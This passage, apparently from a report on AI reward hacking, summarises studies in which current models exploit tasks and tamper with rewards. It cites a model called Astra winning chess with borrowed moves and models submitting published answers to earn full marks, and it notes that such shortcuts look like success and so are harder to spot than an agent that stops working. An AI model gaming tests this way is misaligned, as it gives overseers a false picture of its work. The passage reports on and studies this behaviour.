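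In these studies, current models do take trivial solutions, some of them often. The rates apply only to exploiting a task and tampering with a reward, because none of the studies gave a model the chance to rewrite its own goal. Astra's borrowed chess moves and the published answers in the hacking tests earned full marks without the work those tests were meant to measure, and both produced something that looked like success, a won game or a correct answer. An agent that stopped working would be much easier to notice, and there is little sign in these studies that current models do this when a more convincing shortcut is available.
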